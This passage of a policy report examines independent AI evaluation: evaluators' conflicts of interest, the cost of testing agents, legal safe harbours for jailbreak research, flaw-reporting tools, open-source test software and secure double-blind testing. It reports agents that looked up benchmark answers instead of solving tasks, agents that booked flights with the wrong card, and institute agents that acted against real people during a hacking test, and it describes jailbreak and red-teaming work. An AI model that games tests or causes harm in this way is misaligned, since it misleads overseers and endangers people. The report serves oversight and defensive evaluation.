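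A limit on the share of revenue an evaluator can get from one developer would hardly affect a large consultancy. A firm with $50 billion in revenue could take $200 million a year from a developer, only 0.4% of the total. Yet its evaluation team might depend on that developer for all its work, and other teams might earn much more by selling the developer's products. Regulators should therefore apply a limit to the evaluation team as well as to the whole firm, and ask separately about the firm's other business with the developer. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole easily meets the financial part of that condition, but its evaluation team may not.

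### Equity and careers

People who leave an AI company often keep shares they cannot sell for some time. If they become evaluators, they may lose money by reporting a serious problem. Selling the shares or staying out of the evaluation removes the conflict, while disclosure only tells readers about it.

A less obvious conflict arises when a developer's competitor owns part of its evaluator. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and may still hold the stake. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But an investor might want harsh findings about a competitor, and OpenAI has reason to ask who could learn its secrets. A possible rule comes from two American heart associations, which bar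 members of their medical guideline panels from voting on a recommendation if they have ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion.

An evaluator may also hope for a job at the company. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, because its checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks researchers to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

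Bak-Coleman found several cases that the checklist question missed. One contributor to METR's study of OpenAI and three other developers had recently left OpenAI. A co-writer of Transluce's mental health report, which covered GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's system card. A member of the team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with the company about a job.

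The last case is the most troubling because the evaluator could still gain or lose something depending on what the report said. METR disclosed the talks even though the checklist question allowed it to answer "no", but it would have been better to take the person off the project. One person's judgement can matter a good deal in a team of about two and a half full-time staff.

Cooling-off periods make it harder to recruit evaluators. Developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and most of them would earn less at a non-profit evaluator. If people who worked at METR for a year couldn't join a developer for several years afterwards, fewer would apply. A short ban, together with disclosure of any relevant job in the previous four years, would keep more of these experts available. The rule should be stricter for job negotiations during an evaluation, since the evaluator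 can easily postpone the talks or leave the project.

### Friends and housemates

Gyges considers METR's personal connections a more serious problem than its funding. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally have a conflict of interest, and that the same concern extends to the accountant's managers.

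Funders belong to the same social world as evaluators and AI developers. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of the funder's staff are active in, or have close personal ties to, organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. Gyges notes that Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that several prominent METR employees previously held senior positions at Coefficient Giving.

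These connections might affect a report without anyone intending it. People tend to believe their friends' explanations and may hesitate to publish something that would damage a friend's career. Friendship can also help an evaluator, because staff may tell a friend about a problem they would not mention to a stranger. Nobody has measured which effect is larger at METR. Gyges documents a conflict of interest but does not identify any finding that the conflict changed.

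METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose in its assessments any that remain. METR refuses developers' money, bans donations from their employees and disclosed the job talks, all of which is consistent with that policy. But readers can't tell from a general statement that "some staff" have strong ties whether those people worked on a particular assessment. METR could state in each report how many contributors had close personal ties to the developer and whether any of them made the main judgements, without naming anyone or describing their private lives.

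Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results. The firm would need to see more than METR could reasonably make public, but it could confirm that people with close ties had stayed out of the relevant decisions. METR would find it hard to object in principle, because it asks developers to accept a similar arrangement when it examines their confidential records.

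## How can academic researchers take part?

University researchers can test a released model with an ordinary account, and their salaries do not depend on whether the developer likes the result. But the account's terms forbid much of the testing they want to do, and running AI agents can cost more than a research group can afford. They also usually start testing after the developer has decided to release the model.

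### What universities add

Much of what the public knows about weak safeguards comes from academic work on released models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that requests in languages with little training data could get past GPT-4's safeguards. Universities also employ linguists, doctors and lawyers, who know subjects that few specialist evaluators cover.

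Academics also improve testing methods. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a team led from Princeton University ran nine models as agents on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search the records of what the agents did. The team reports that some agents looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the tasks, and that others booked flights with the wrong credit card. The scores alone would not have revealed this. The team also found that one of its own agent set-ups had leaked test data, and withdrew the results. It shares its records so that other researchers can look for mistakes it missed.

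Peer review provides another check, but it is slow. The leaderboard included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025. The team posted its paper in October, and the peer-reviewed version appeared at a conference in 2026. Posting early gives readers the results sooner, but before reviewers have checked them. Even the two months between August and October would be too long to influence a release decision when evaluators get a few weeks with a model.

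### What it costs to test an agent

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the costs of many evaluations, including these:

| Evaluation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One agent on GAIA, a test of web research and reasoning, with the most expensive set-up | $2,800 |
| One agent on PaperBench, which asks it to replicate 20 machine-learning papers | $9,500 |
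| The Princeton leaderboard: nine models, nine benchmarks, 21,730 attempts at tasks | $40,000 |
| The same leaderboard with every test run eight times | $320,000 |

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later calculated a total of about $46,000 for 242 agent runs from the leaderboard's records. This total reflects the additional agents the team had tested by then.

The repeated tests matter because agents are unreliable. On one customer-service benchmark, success fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when an agent had to succeed on all eight attempts. Researchers can often cut the cost of older, fixed-question benchmarks by a factor of 100 or more and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best methods cut the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, so the $320,000 study would still cost at least $90,000.

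Spending more does not always give a better result. On a test of web browsing, one agent completed 40% of tasks at a cost of $1,577, while another completed 42% for $171. But finding the best set-up requires paying to try several. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, which invalidates earlier results, so researchers may have to pay to repeat the tests.

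Safety tests that use long agent runs cost even more. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens it read and $75 per million it wrote. At those prices, the three billion tokens in the earlier example of a two-week evaluation would cost at least $45,000, before any discount for repeated text. Developers give METR the tokens for such evaluations for free.

The Princeton University team behind the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* relied partly on developers too. OpenAI and Google gave the team credits to test their models, and Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and Princeton itself gave grants, according to the leaderboard's website. A team with free credits from only some developers has a financial reason to test those developers' models more often. According to the website, the team has paused adding new models while it studies how reliable agents are.

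### Terms of use, bans and lawsuits

A researcher who tries to jailbreak a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use. The developer can then close the account, often without giving a reason. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. It repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, one of Longpre's co-authors, who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. Southen lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and Midjourney also blocked the credit cards and email addresses needed to open new accounts.

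A ban can disrupt more than one project, because a research group may rely on the same account for all its other work. Academics also face some risk of a lawsuit. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and copyright law restricts getting around technical protections. Companies have used both laws against security researchers. The paper's closest AI example is OpenAI's argument that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather evidence for a copyright lawsuit. The newspaper was already suing OpenAI, so the case is weak evidence of how a developer would treat a university.

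According to the paper, these risks lead some researchers to choose safer subjects, wait for someone else to go first, or share findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and it may understate the problem because it leaves out people who were too worried to start.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) finds that LLM terms typically become stricter over time. It gives the example of AI systems for job and police interviews. Organisations have begun to try these out, but some models' terms don't allow academics to test them. The paper proposes a standard "research use" addendum that would allow such work under ethical oversight.

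### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises to researchers who test released models in good faith. Under the legal safe harbour, the developer would promise not to sue. It would treat the testing as authorised, waive the terms that forbid it, and confirm the researcher's good faith if anyone else sued. In return, researchers would stay within an agreed scope, avoid harming users or reading their data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

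If a developer promised not to sue researchers who act in good faith, it would not have the final say on whether someone had done so. A court could decide that afterwards from what the researcher did, so the protection would not depend on who the researcher was. But the promise would cover only civil lawsuits. Generating some kinds of image is a crime in certain places whatever the purpose, and only governments can protect researchers from prosecution.

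Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would promise not to suspend accounts for good-faith research. This promise is harder to keep, because requests from researchers and criminals look much the same to an automated monitor. The paper suggests two ways to tell them apart.

One proposal is for universities, government bodies and non-profits to approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would receive its own API keys from the developer and answer for any misuse of them. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an American programme that shares computing power and other resources with researchers, could help choose the organisations. In social media research, the University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for access to Meta's user data.

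The alternative leaves the decision with the developer but lets researchers appeal. They would register their names, API keys, affiliations, topics and timetable before starting. If the monitor flagged an account, the developer would compare its activity with the registered plan. The developer could suspend an unregistered account at once. A registered researcher who was suspended anyway could appeal, ideally to independent reviewers.

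Approval by outside organisations is the better option because it takes the choice away from a company that might be embarrassed by the findings. The paper acknowledges that developers could still undermine it by accepting only a few partners or excluding critics. Both options also favour people affiliated with institutions. Registration would involve checking for affiliation with a recognised research body, which an independent artist like Southen might not have.

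### Which developers have adopted it?

OpenAI acted first, extending its existing safe harbour for security research to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, although the paper found the scope of this protection unclear. At the time, Anthropic and Meta protected only security research and kept sole discretion over what counted as good faith. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if researchers reported any harmful output. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

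In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that any organisation can adopt. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that adopters promise not to take legal action and to support researchers whom third parties sue. The article names no frontier developer among the adopters, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's questions.

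According to CyberScoop's description of its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports a researcher's right to publish but asks to coordinate the timing. The policy also limits researchers to the actions "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That limit makes sense for a break-in, where one success is enough, but it would work badly for research on model behaviour, because a researcher may need hundreds of attempts to measure how often a jailbreak works.

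In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which rewards people for reporting safety and abuse risks that are not security flaws. These steps bring OpenAI closest to the 2024 proposal, but they do not let anyone outside the company decide who qualifies.

### Reporting one flaw to every affected developer

Researchers who are allowed to look for flaws also need somewhere to report them. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said at a workshop described by Stanford HAI that his procedure for AI flaws was to write a paper and post it online. It was unclear whom else to tell, since a flaw in one model can affect every company that builds on it.

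*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems. Three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had 7 to 53 questions, and most did not ask for details that developers need, such as the model's exact version and whether the person used it through a website or an API. The survey found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

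Their reporting tool, also called FLARE-AI, builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by many of the same researchers. The approach combines a standard report, disclosure programmes that accept every kind of flaw, and a way to send one report to all affected developers. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Suppose, for example, that a doctoral student finds a sentence that makes models from three developers write phishing emails.

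1. The form asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The student answers no, yes and no, so the form treats the flaw as a vulnerability. A yes to the last question would have stopped the report and directed the student to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal.
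2. The student enters the three models and their versions, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. Only six answers are compulsory, though the form has room for up to 30. It also shows which of the developers' policies the flaw might violate.
3. The tool turns the answers into a file that other software can read. The student can download the file and stop there, since the tool keeps no copy.
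4. If the student chooses to send it, the tool suggests recipients based on the models named. These could include the three developers, a public database of AI flaws and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws.
5. Each developer tries to reproduce the flaw and fix it. The student publishes after an agreed delay.

The tool makes the first four steps much easier but cannot force a developer to complete the fifth. If two developers fix the flaw and the third does nothing, publishing the flaw puts the third developer's customers at risk, but withholding it leaves them unaware of the flaw. A coordinator can press the slow developer and set a common date.

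Another weakness is that the student may not have tested every vulnerable model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that companies and government agencies subscribe to reports by tag, such as the name of a model or "Impacts: Cybersecurity". A fourth developer that subscribed to reports about a type of attack could then check its own model.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 96 AI vendors had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and seven explicitly refused reports about AI. The seven included Tripadvisor and the bank Nubank, which offer AI features but do not build frontier models. Their customers would depend on the model's developer to fix flaws in the AI.

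### The routes now open

Academics who want more than an ordinary account can apply for several kinds of help:

| Route | Terms and size | Reaches models before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic | Credits for one project at a time; researchers must reapply, and the usage policy still applies | Generally no |
| Anthropic's plan for scientists | 10,000 free or discounted seats for verified research groups | No |
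| OpenAI's red-teaming network | OpenAI selects the members and commissions the work, sometimes for only 5 to 10 hours a year | Sometimes |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Open to the public; rewards reports on the risks OpenAI lists | No |
| Grant from a government institute | Pays for research but does not oblige a developer to give access | Not by itself |
| Secondment to a government institute | The researcher works under the institute's agreements with developers | Yes, if the institute has the model |

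OpenAI also runs a bounty for jailbreaks related to biology. OpenAI selects the participants, and they sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Academics who get early access to a model tend to face limits on what they can publish. Red teamers and seconded researchers must respect confidentiality agreements, so they give up some of the freedom that makes academic work valuable. Access programmes are not clearly better, since Adan and colleagues found that none of the commercial programmes they examined disclosed its rules on what researchers may publish. A university could avoid part of this problem by writing a test and letting an evaluator with early access run it, on condition that the results are published when the model is released.

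Many of these programmes are also meant to help scientists use AI, rather than test it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten that were open in September 2026. Nine stated who was eligible, but six did not state how long access lasted. For eight or nine, depending on how the study's AI-assisted coding classified them, the public terms did not show that a researcher could start the intended work without further permission from their university.

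A university that wants to take part in pre-release testing would need to settle its approvals in advance, because they can take longer than the testing itself. Evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lavinda, a chemist, had won a workspace with 25 seats for a research group and asked the university's IT department whether the group could use it. Eighteen days later, the department had not given a substantive reply. This is one case, and nobody has measured how common such delays are.

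### Would wider access help attackers?

Developers worry that criminals would claim to be researchers, and that easier reporting would overwhelm their staff with weak reports. Software companies have faced both problems for about three decades. They responded by publishing rules for outside testers, arranging time to fix flaws before they were disclosed, and often paying for useful reports. Longpre and colleagues cite studies finding that disclosure by outsiders improved security and led companies to release fixes sooner. American civilian agencies now have to publish such rules for their own systems.

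Criminals gain little from a safe harbour, since they can already ignore the terms of use and open accounts under false names. If they break the rules for researchers, the developer can still ban or sue them. The more realistic danger is that a developer might delay closing a suspicious account while it checks whether the owner is a registered researcher. The 2024 proposal reduces this danger by letting developers suspend unregistered accounts immediately, but acknowledges that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

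Weak reports are a more serious problem. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's bounty programme rewarded reports of 409 security flaws between April 2023 and March 2026. This shows that outsiders find real problems, but not how many useless reports OpenAI's staff also had to read. FLARE-AI collects the information developers need, but it also lets someone send one bad report to dozens of organisations at once. Its creators have not yet measured whether it saves developers time.

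One solution is to demand better evidence. At a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, participants had to submit statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. A developer could similarly ask researchers how many times they tried an attack and how often it worked, and give priority to reports that include these numbers.

The comparison with software is weakest for fixes, because a programmer can often fix a bug completely, but a fix for one jailbreak may leave similar ones working. The AI Security Institute expected this with GPT-5.6. If a developer has no complete fix after 90 days, researchers can publish the type of attack and its success rate while withholding the prompts that work.

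## How can open-source contributors take part?

Open-source contributors publish code that anyone can read, use and change, and academic researchers often use it to test models. Some contributors are volunteers, and others work for universities, companies or governments. They also write tests, publish results and release open-weight models. Few of them have access to unreleased models, but the evaluators who do often use their tools.

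### Software for running tests

EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness helps researchers run the same tests on different models and score them in the same way. EleutherAI's *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* explains why this is needed, since results change with the details of the set-up and other researchers often cannot reproduce them. The AI Security Institute's Inspect handles multi-step tests and keeps detailed logs. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a very large scale in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it.

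A guide from Hugging Face, Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman's *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (2026), explains how such software works with an example from a physics laboratory. The agent has to analyse Raman spectra of graphene, patterns of scattered light whose peaks reveal defects in the material. PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), describes the parts of the test. In one run:

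1. The evaluation harness starts a container, an isolated environment with a fixed set of files and programs, so that every run begins in the same state.
2. The agent receives its instructions and the data.
3. The agent harness turns the model's replies into commands and sends the output back to the model, until the agent finishes or runs out of time.
4. A program called a verifier checks the files the agent has left behind.
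5. The evaluation harness saves the score and the trace, which is the full record of messages and commands. It then starts the next run.

The agent harness is part of the system being tested, and the evaluation harness is the software used to measure that system. The guide cites a study in which changing the agent harness lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy on a benchmark by up to 29.9 percentage points. The gap shrank when the researchers allowed more time per task, so they attributed it more to the time limit than to ability.

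A weak verifier can invalidate a test. The guide's creators wrote a script that read off the height of each peak instead of fitting a curve to it, which was the main step. The script produced the expected ratio on all eight tasks, and a verifier that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks, so they added a check on the fitted values. The traces also showed that, of 13 failed runs by the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, 11 had produced no results file and only two had a bad fit. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model was bad at physics.

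Widely used agent benchmarks often have flaws. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) cites audits that found incomplete verifiers, test software that agents could exploit, and missing statistical tests. If a benchmark's code is public, open-source contributors can find these flaws before a developer or government relies on the results. They also need to read the traces of agents' runs, which can be extremely long. In October 2026, the Institute released *Transect*, an open-source tool that turns a trace into an interactive report, so that a reviewer can check an AI judge's interpretation against the original text.

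### Tests and repeatable results

Contributors also supply the tests. Inspect Evals, a separate project from Inspect, is a public collection of evaluations that run on the Institute's software. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes how the project's organisers train volunteers in groups that run for five weeks, each with a project manager and five to ten engineers. The volunteers take an evaluation from a research paper, write a plan that the manager and another volunteer review, and then turn the evaluation into working code. The organisers prefer tests of agents to simple question-and-answer tests, and they want published results that the new version can be compared with.

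Outsiders rarely confirm published scores, so readers usually cannot tell whether anyone else would get the same number. The Korean summary cites a study of evaluation reports which found that only one source had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations.

In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, hosted by Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the University of Edinburgh, launched Every Eval Ever. The project collects evaluation results from developers and third parties in a common format. According to EvalEval's guide to the project, these results are otherwise scattered across papers, leaderboards, blog posts and software logs. In September, the Coalition and the AI Security Institute presented their work on repeatable results in *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). The Institute's tool, Inspect, records how a test ran,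 and a common format makes it easier to compare that record with someone else's.

Hugging Face has a related system, *Community Evals* (2026), in which anyone can propose a score for a model on its website, and a badge marks results that others can reproduce. The badge gives some protection against invented or careless numbers, but none against a badly designed test, such as the weak verifier that would have given the graphene shortcut full marks every time.

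*Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, November 2026) describes a run of a private Google benchmark, Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, on six open models. Each task was a container holding a whole project, and an agent might make hundreds of tool calls to finish it. Such tests usually require a powerful workstation that stays on for a day. Rogge ran everything on Hugging Face's servers, including the containers and trace storage, and published the code. This makes large agent tests practical for people without their own equipment, although someone still has to pay for the computing.

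Only the test was private in that case. With an unreleased model, the developer also has a secret to protect.

### Open-weight models as test beds

Anyone can develop an evaluation method on an open-weight model before asking a developer for access. Researchers can keep an unchanged copy of the model, fine-tune it, read its activations, or compare several sizes. *AuditBench* relied on this freedom for its 56 versions of Llama.

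Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* (2026) reports an experiment that would have been harder with closed models. The company tested whether new commands and instructions would help agents use one of its software libraries by running open models of different sizes on the same hardware, with and without the changes. The largest models finished faster with the changes, but Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, fell from 67% of tasks correct with a basic installation to 43% with the new instructions. According to its traces, this was because in 39 of 56 runs it either tried to call the new command as if it were a built-in tool, or decided that it had no way to run a model and gave up.

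A tool that brings out one model's full ability may hinder another, so an evaluator who develops a harness on a small open model should not assume it will work on a frontier model. Other methods may fail to transfer for different reasons. For instance, a technique that detects deception in an open model may miss it in a more capable one.

Open models can also help evaluators read dangerous material. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the July breach, commercial American models refused to process logs that contained attack code, so Hugging Face ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. An evaluator who uses a closed model to grade hacking tests could face the same refusals.

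### How can an open community test a secret model?

A developer will not give thousands of strangers a model it has not released, and an open community cannot promise to keep a secret. There are several ways around this, all with costs:

| Option | What contributors can see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors write tests, and a trusted body runs them | The published results | They cannot adapt the test to the model's answers |
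| The developer or an institute vets a few contributors | The model | Confidentiality agreements, and most of the community stays outside |
| Someone offers bounties | For new tests, usually not the model; for flaws, usually a released model | Whoever pays decides what counts |
| Contributors join a limited release | The model, before most customers | Little time, and some customers already have the model |
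| Software hides the test and the model from each other | The results both sides agree to release | Difficult engineering, and the developer must still cooperate |

In November 2024, the AI Security Institute offered a bounty for new evaluations and agent software that could help assess dangerous capabilities. Contributors to such a scheme do not need access to a secret model, because the Institute can run the winning tests under its own agreements with developers.

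To test a model during a limited release, open-source contributors would need to have their tests ready before it arrived. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to trusted partners 13 days before its general release. Even if open-source contributors had been among them, they would have had much less than the five weeks that Inspect Evals allows its volunteers to turn an existing paper into a working test.

The last option in the table became more realistic in August 2026, when Google DeepMind announced a pilot of double-blind evaluation (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The developer and evaluator combine their confidential material only inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read what is being processed. PySyft, open-source software with more than 400 contributors, managed the submission,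 approval and running of each party's material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's institute used its own.

This addresses Bucknall and colleagues' 2025 criticism that existing methods did too little to protect evaluators' secrets. But the pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that was already public, and the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud. The method also suits prepared questions better than red teaming, in which a person reads each answer and decides what to try next. The pilot did not show that a volunteer's test can be run on an unreleased frontier model, though the American government is interested in the method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable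 Secure AI Evaluations* announces joint research on evaluations in which the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential.

Writing tests for a trusted body is the best of these options for most contributors. It requires no new technology, and the developer has to trust only an evaluator it already works with. The main weakness is that the trusted body chooses which tests to run, so it should publish its criteria and explain its rejections.

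### From a submitted test to a published result

Suppose a volunteer who maintains a popular software package worries that AI agents will approve malicious changes to open-source code. The example and its numbers are invented, but existing tools could handle each step.

1. The volunteer writes 100 proposed code changes. Half contain a hidden backdoor, and half are harmless, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.
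2. The volunteer tries the test on open-weight models and reads the traces. In one run the agent finds the answers in a file left in the container by mistake, so the volunteer removes the file.
3. Another contributor reviews the code. The volunteer publishes the instructions, the scoring rules and 20 of the changes (ten of each kind) and keeps the other 80 private.
4. The volunteer sends the private changes to a government institute and publishes a hash of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the files.
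5. The institute runs the test on an unreleased model, having agreed with the developer that it may publish the result on the day of release, whatever it is.
6. The agent approves 6 of the 40 private changes with backdoors, or 15%. The institute reports this with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 29%, along with the model version, the agent harness and the token limit.
7. After the release, other contributors run the 20 public changes on the same model and look for mistakes in the method.

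The fifth step is the most likely to fail. Without an agreement beforehand, the developer could decide whether the score is confidential after seeing it. The volunteer should also ask to see the traces after release, or at least those that reveal none of the private changes, because an agent may have approved a backdoor for a reason that the scoring rules did not cover.

The developer also benefits by learning before release that its model may approve about one backdoor in seven. The finding comes from someone who knows how attackers try to get bad code into open-source packages.

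### Leaks, dangerous tests and unpaid work

The usual objection to open tests is that they end up in training data. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* notes that AI benchmarks, unlike university entrance exams, often use the same questions year after year. Many evaluators now keep their questions secret. According to a Korean summary, tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published in October 2026.

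A test with a public half and a private half can reveal a leak. Let *a* be the share of questions a model can solve honestly, and *s* the share of public questions whose answers it has memorised. If the two halves are equally hard, its score on the private half is *a* and its score on the public half is

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*

which gives

*s* = (*P* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

A model that scores 70% on the public half and 50% on the private half has probably memorised about 40% of the public answers. This is a rough estimate, because with 100 questions in each half, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points. The private half loses its value if the developer keeps the questions after a test and trains on them, so contributors have to keep writing new ones.

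Outsiders cannot check questions that are kept secret. Ghosh and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators protect the questions but publish the harness, the scoring method and the reasons for the design. This division is sensible for most tests. Outsiders could find a weak verifier, like the one in the graphene example, from the published code alone.

Some tests would be dangerous to publish even if no model ever trained on them. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may itself contain useful instructions. Running a test can also be dangerous, as the summer's incidents at the AI Security Institute and Irregular showed. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after its agents acted against real people during one test. The pause lasted until the Institute had tightened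 controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. Since even a government institute needed these precautions, volunteers should not run such tests on their own servers.

Open-source contributors can help build tests even when some parts are too dangerous to publish. A volunteer can build the simulated company network that an agent attacks, write the software that logs the agent's actions, or test the monitoring with a harmless task. Vetted specialists can then add the dangerous parts in a secure place. The volunteer would not see the complete test, but other people could reuse the public parts.

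The objection about continuity is harder to answer. A developer preparing a release needs tests that work that week, and the volunteer who maintains them may have changed jobs or lost interest. Even successful projects stop. For example, Hugging Face has archived its Open LLM Leaderboard, which had evaluated more than 11,000 models since 2023.

Money would solve much of this problem, and the amounts are small by industry standards. Arcadia Impact asked donors for $50,000 to keep its *Inspect Evals* collection running, which is what Anthropic plans to spend on its Accenture partnership in a little over two hours. At the time, the collection held more than 90 evaluations, and the British and American institutes, METR and the research organisation RAND all used it.

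The project survived, and a new version, *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), appeared on 23 November. Jay, the project's head of technology and standards, wrote in a forum comment that the AI Security Institute pays Arcadia Impact to maintain it. Volunteers contribute tests, while paid staff review them and keep the code working. Other projects could copy this arrangement, but it would be safer if several users shared the cost, since a single funder could end the project by cancelling one contract.

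### Could Hugging Face evaluate Anthropic's models?

Open-source contributors may soon have a representative of sorts among the evaluators with special access, as Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face in October 2026. On the day of that announcement, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer and a co-author of the guide, spoke at a TechCrunch conference about what a good evaluator needs. According to EconoTimes, she said that reviewers need expertise that fits the system they assess, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Other people may need a model's weights to repeat a test. Evaluators who ignore the agent harness may misjudge an agent, because a better harness can let a weaker model beat a stronger one, but assessing a complete agent is still expensive.

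Hugging Face meets some of these requirements well. It has built testing software, run a large leaderboard and helped the EvalEval Coalition make results easier to compare. Its staff also study social impacts, which the evaluators Anthropic has named do not specialise in. But most of this experience comes from benchmarks and open models, and Hugging Face has much less experience with biological weapons or loss of control than SecureBio or METR. Solaiman's point about expertise is therefore a reason to give it only part of the work.

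Tests of Claude would be hard for other researchers to repeat because Anthropic does not release its weights. Hugging Face could reduce this problem by also running every test on an open-weight model and publishing that version in full. Other researchers could then check whether the method worked, even if they could not repeat the result for Claude.

Hugging Face's independence is less certain. On 3 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the company for about $12.93 billion (Xinhua, *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD*, 2026). The purchase was not yet complete, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave no closing date. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Huang promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. He also listed model evaluation among the things Nvidia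 could help improve.

These promises protect people who use the website, but they would not stop Nvidia from influencing an evaluation. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, and it has released more than 500 models of its own on Hugging Face. In November 2025, it announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Under Anthropic's rule, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Hugging Face might hold no equity in Anthropic but still belong to a company that does. The rule would need to cover parent companies to have much effect.

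It is hard to predict which way Nvidia's interests would bias a report. As an investor and supplier, it would want Anthropic to do well, but as a publisher of open models, it might welcome bad news about a closed competitor. Hugging Face has a similar interest, because its business depends on people choosing open models. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would rule out an evaluator owned by a developer, and Nvidia is arguably a developer.

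If the purchase goes through, Hugging Face could limit the damage by giving its evaluation team full control over its reports and by disclosing Nvidia's investments in, and sales to, the companies the team tests. It could also contribute without sending anyone into Anthropic. Its staff and the wider community could write tests in public, and METR's team, which is already inside, could run them. Nvidia would then have no say over the results, and contributors without an Anthropic laptop could still help decide what the company's models are tested for.

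## What do laws and standards require?

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires outsiders to test a frontier model, so Anthropic can decide whether to let groups such as Hugging Face or METR test its models. The European Union comes closest to requiring outside testing. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but these will examine a company's compliance rather than its models.

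### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models "with systemic risk", including through adversarial testing, but lets the developers' own staff do this. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual threshold in American laws.

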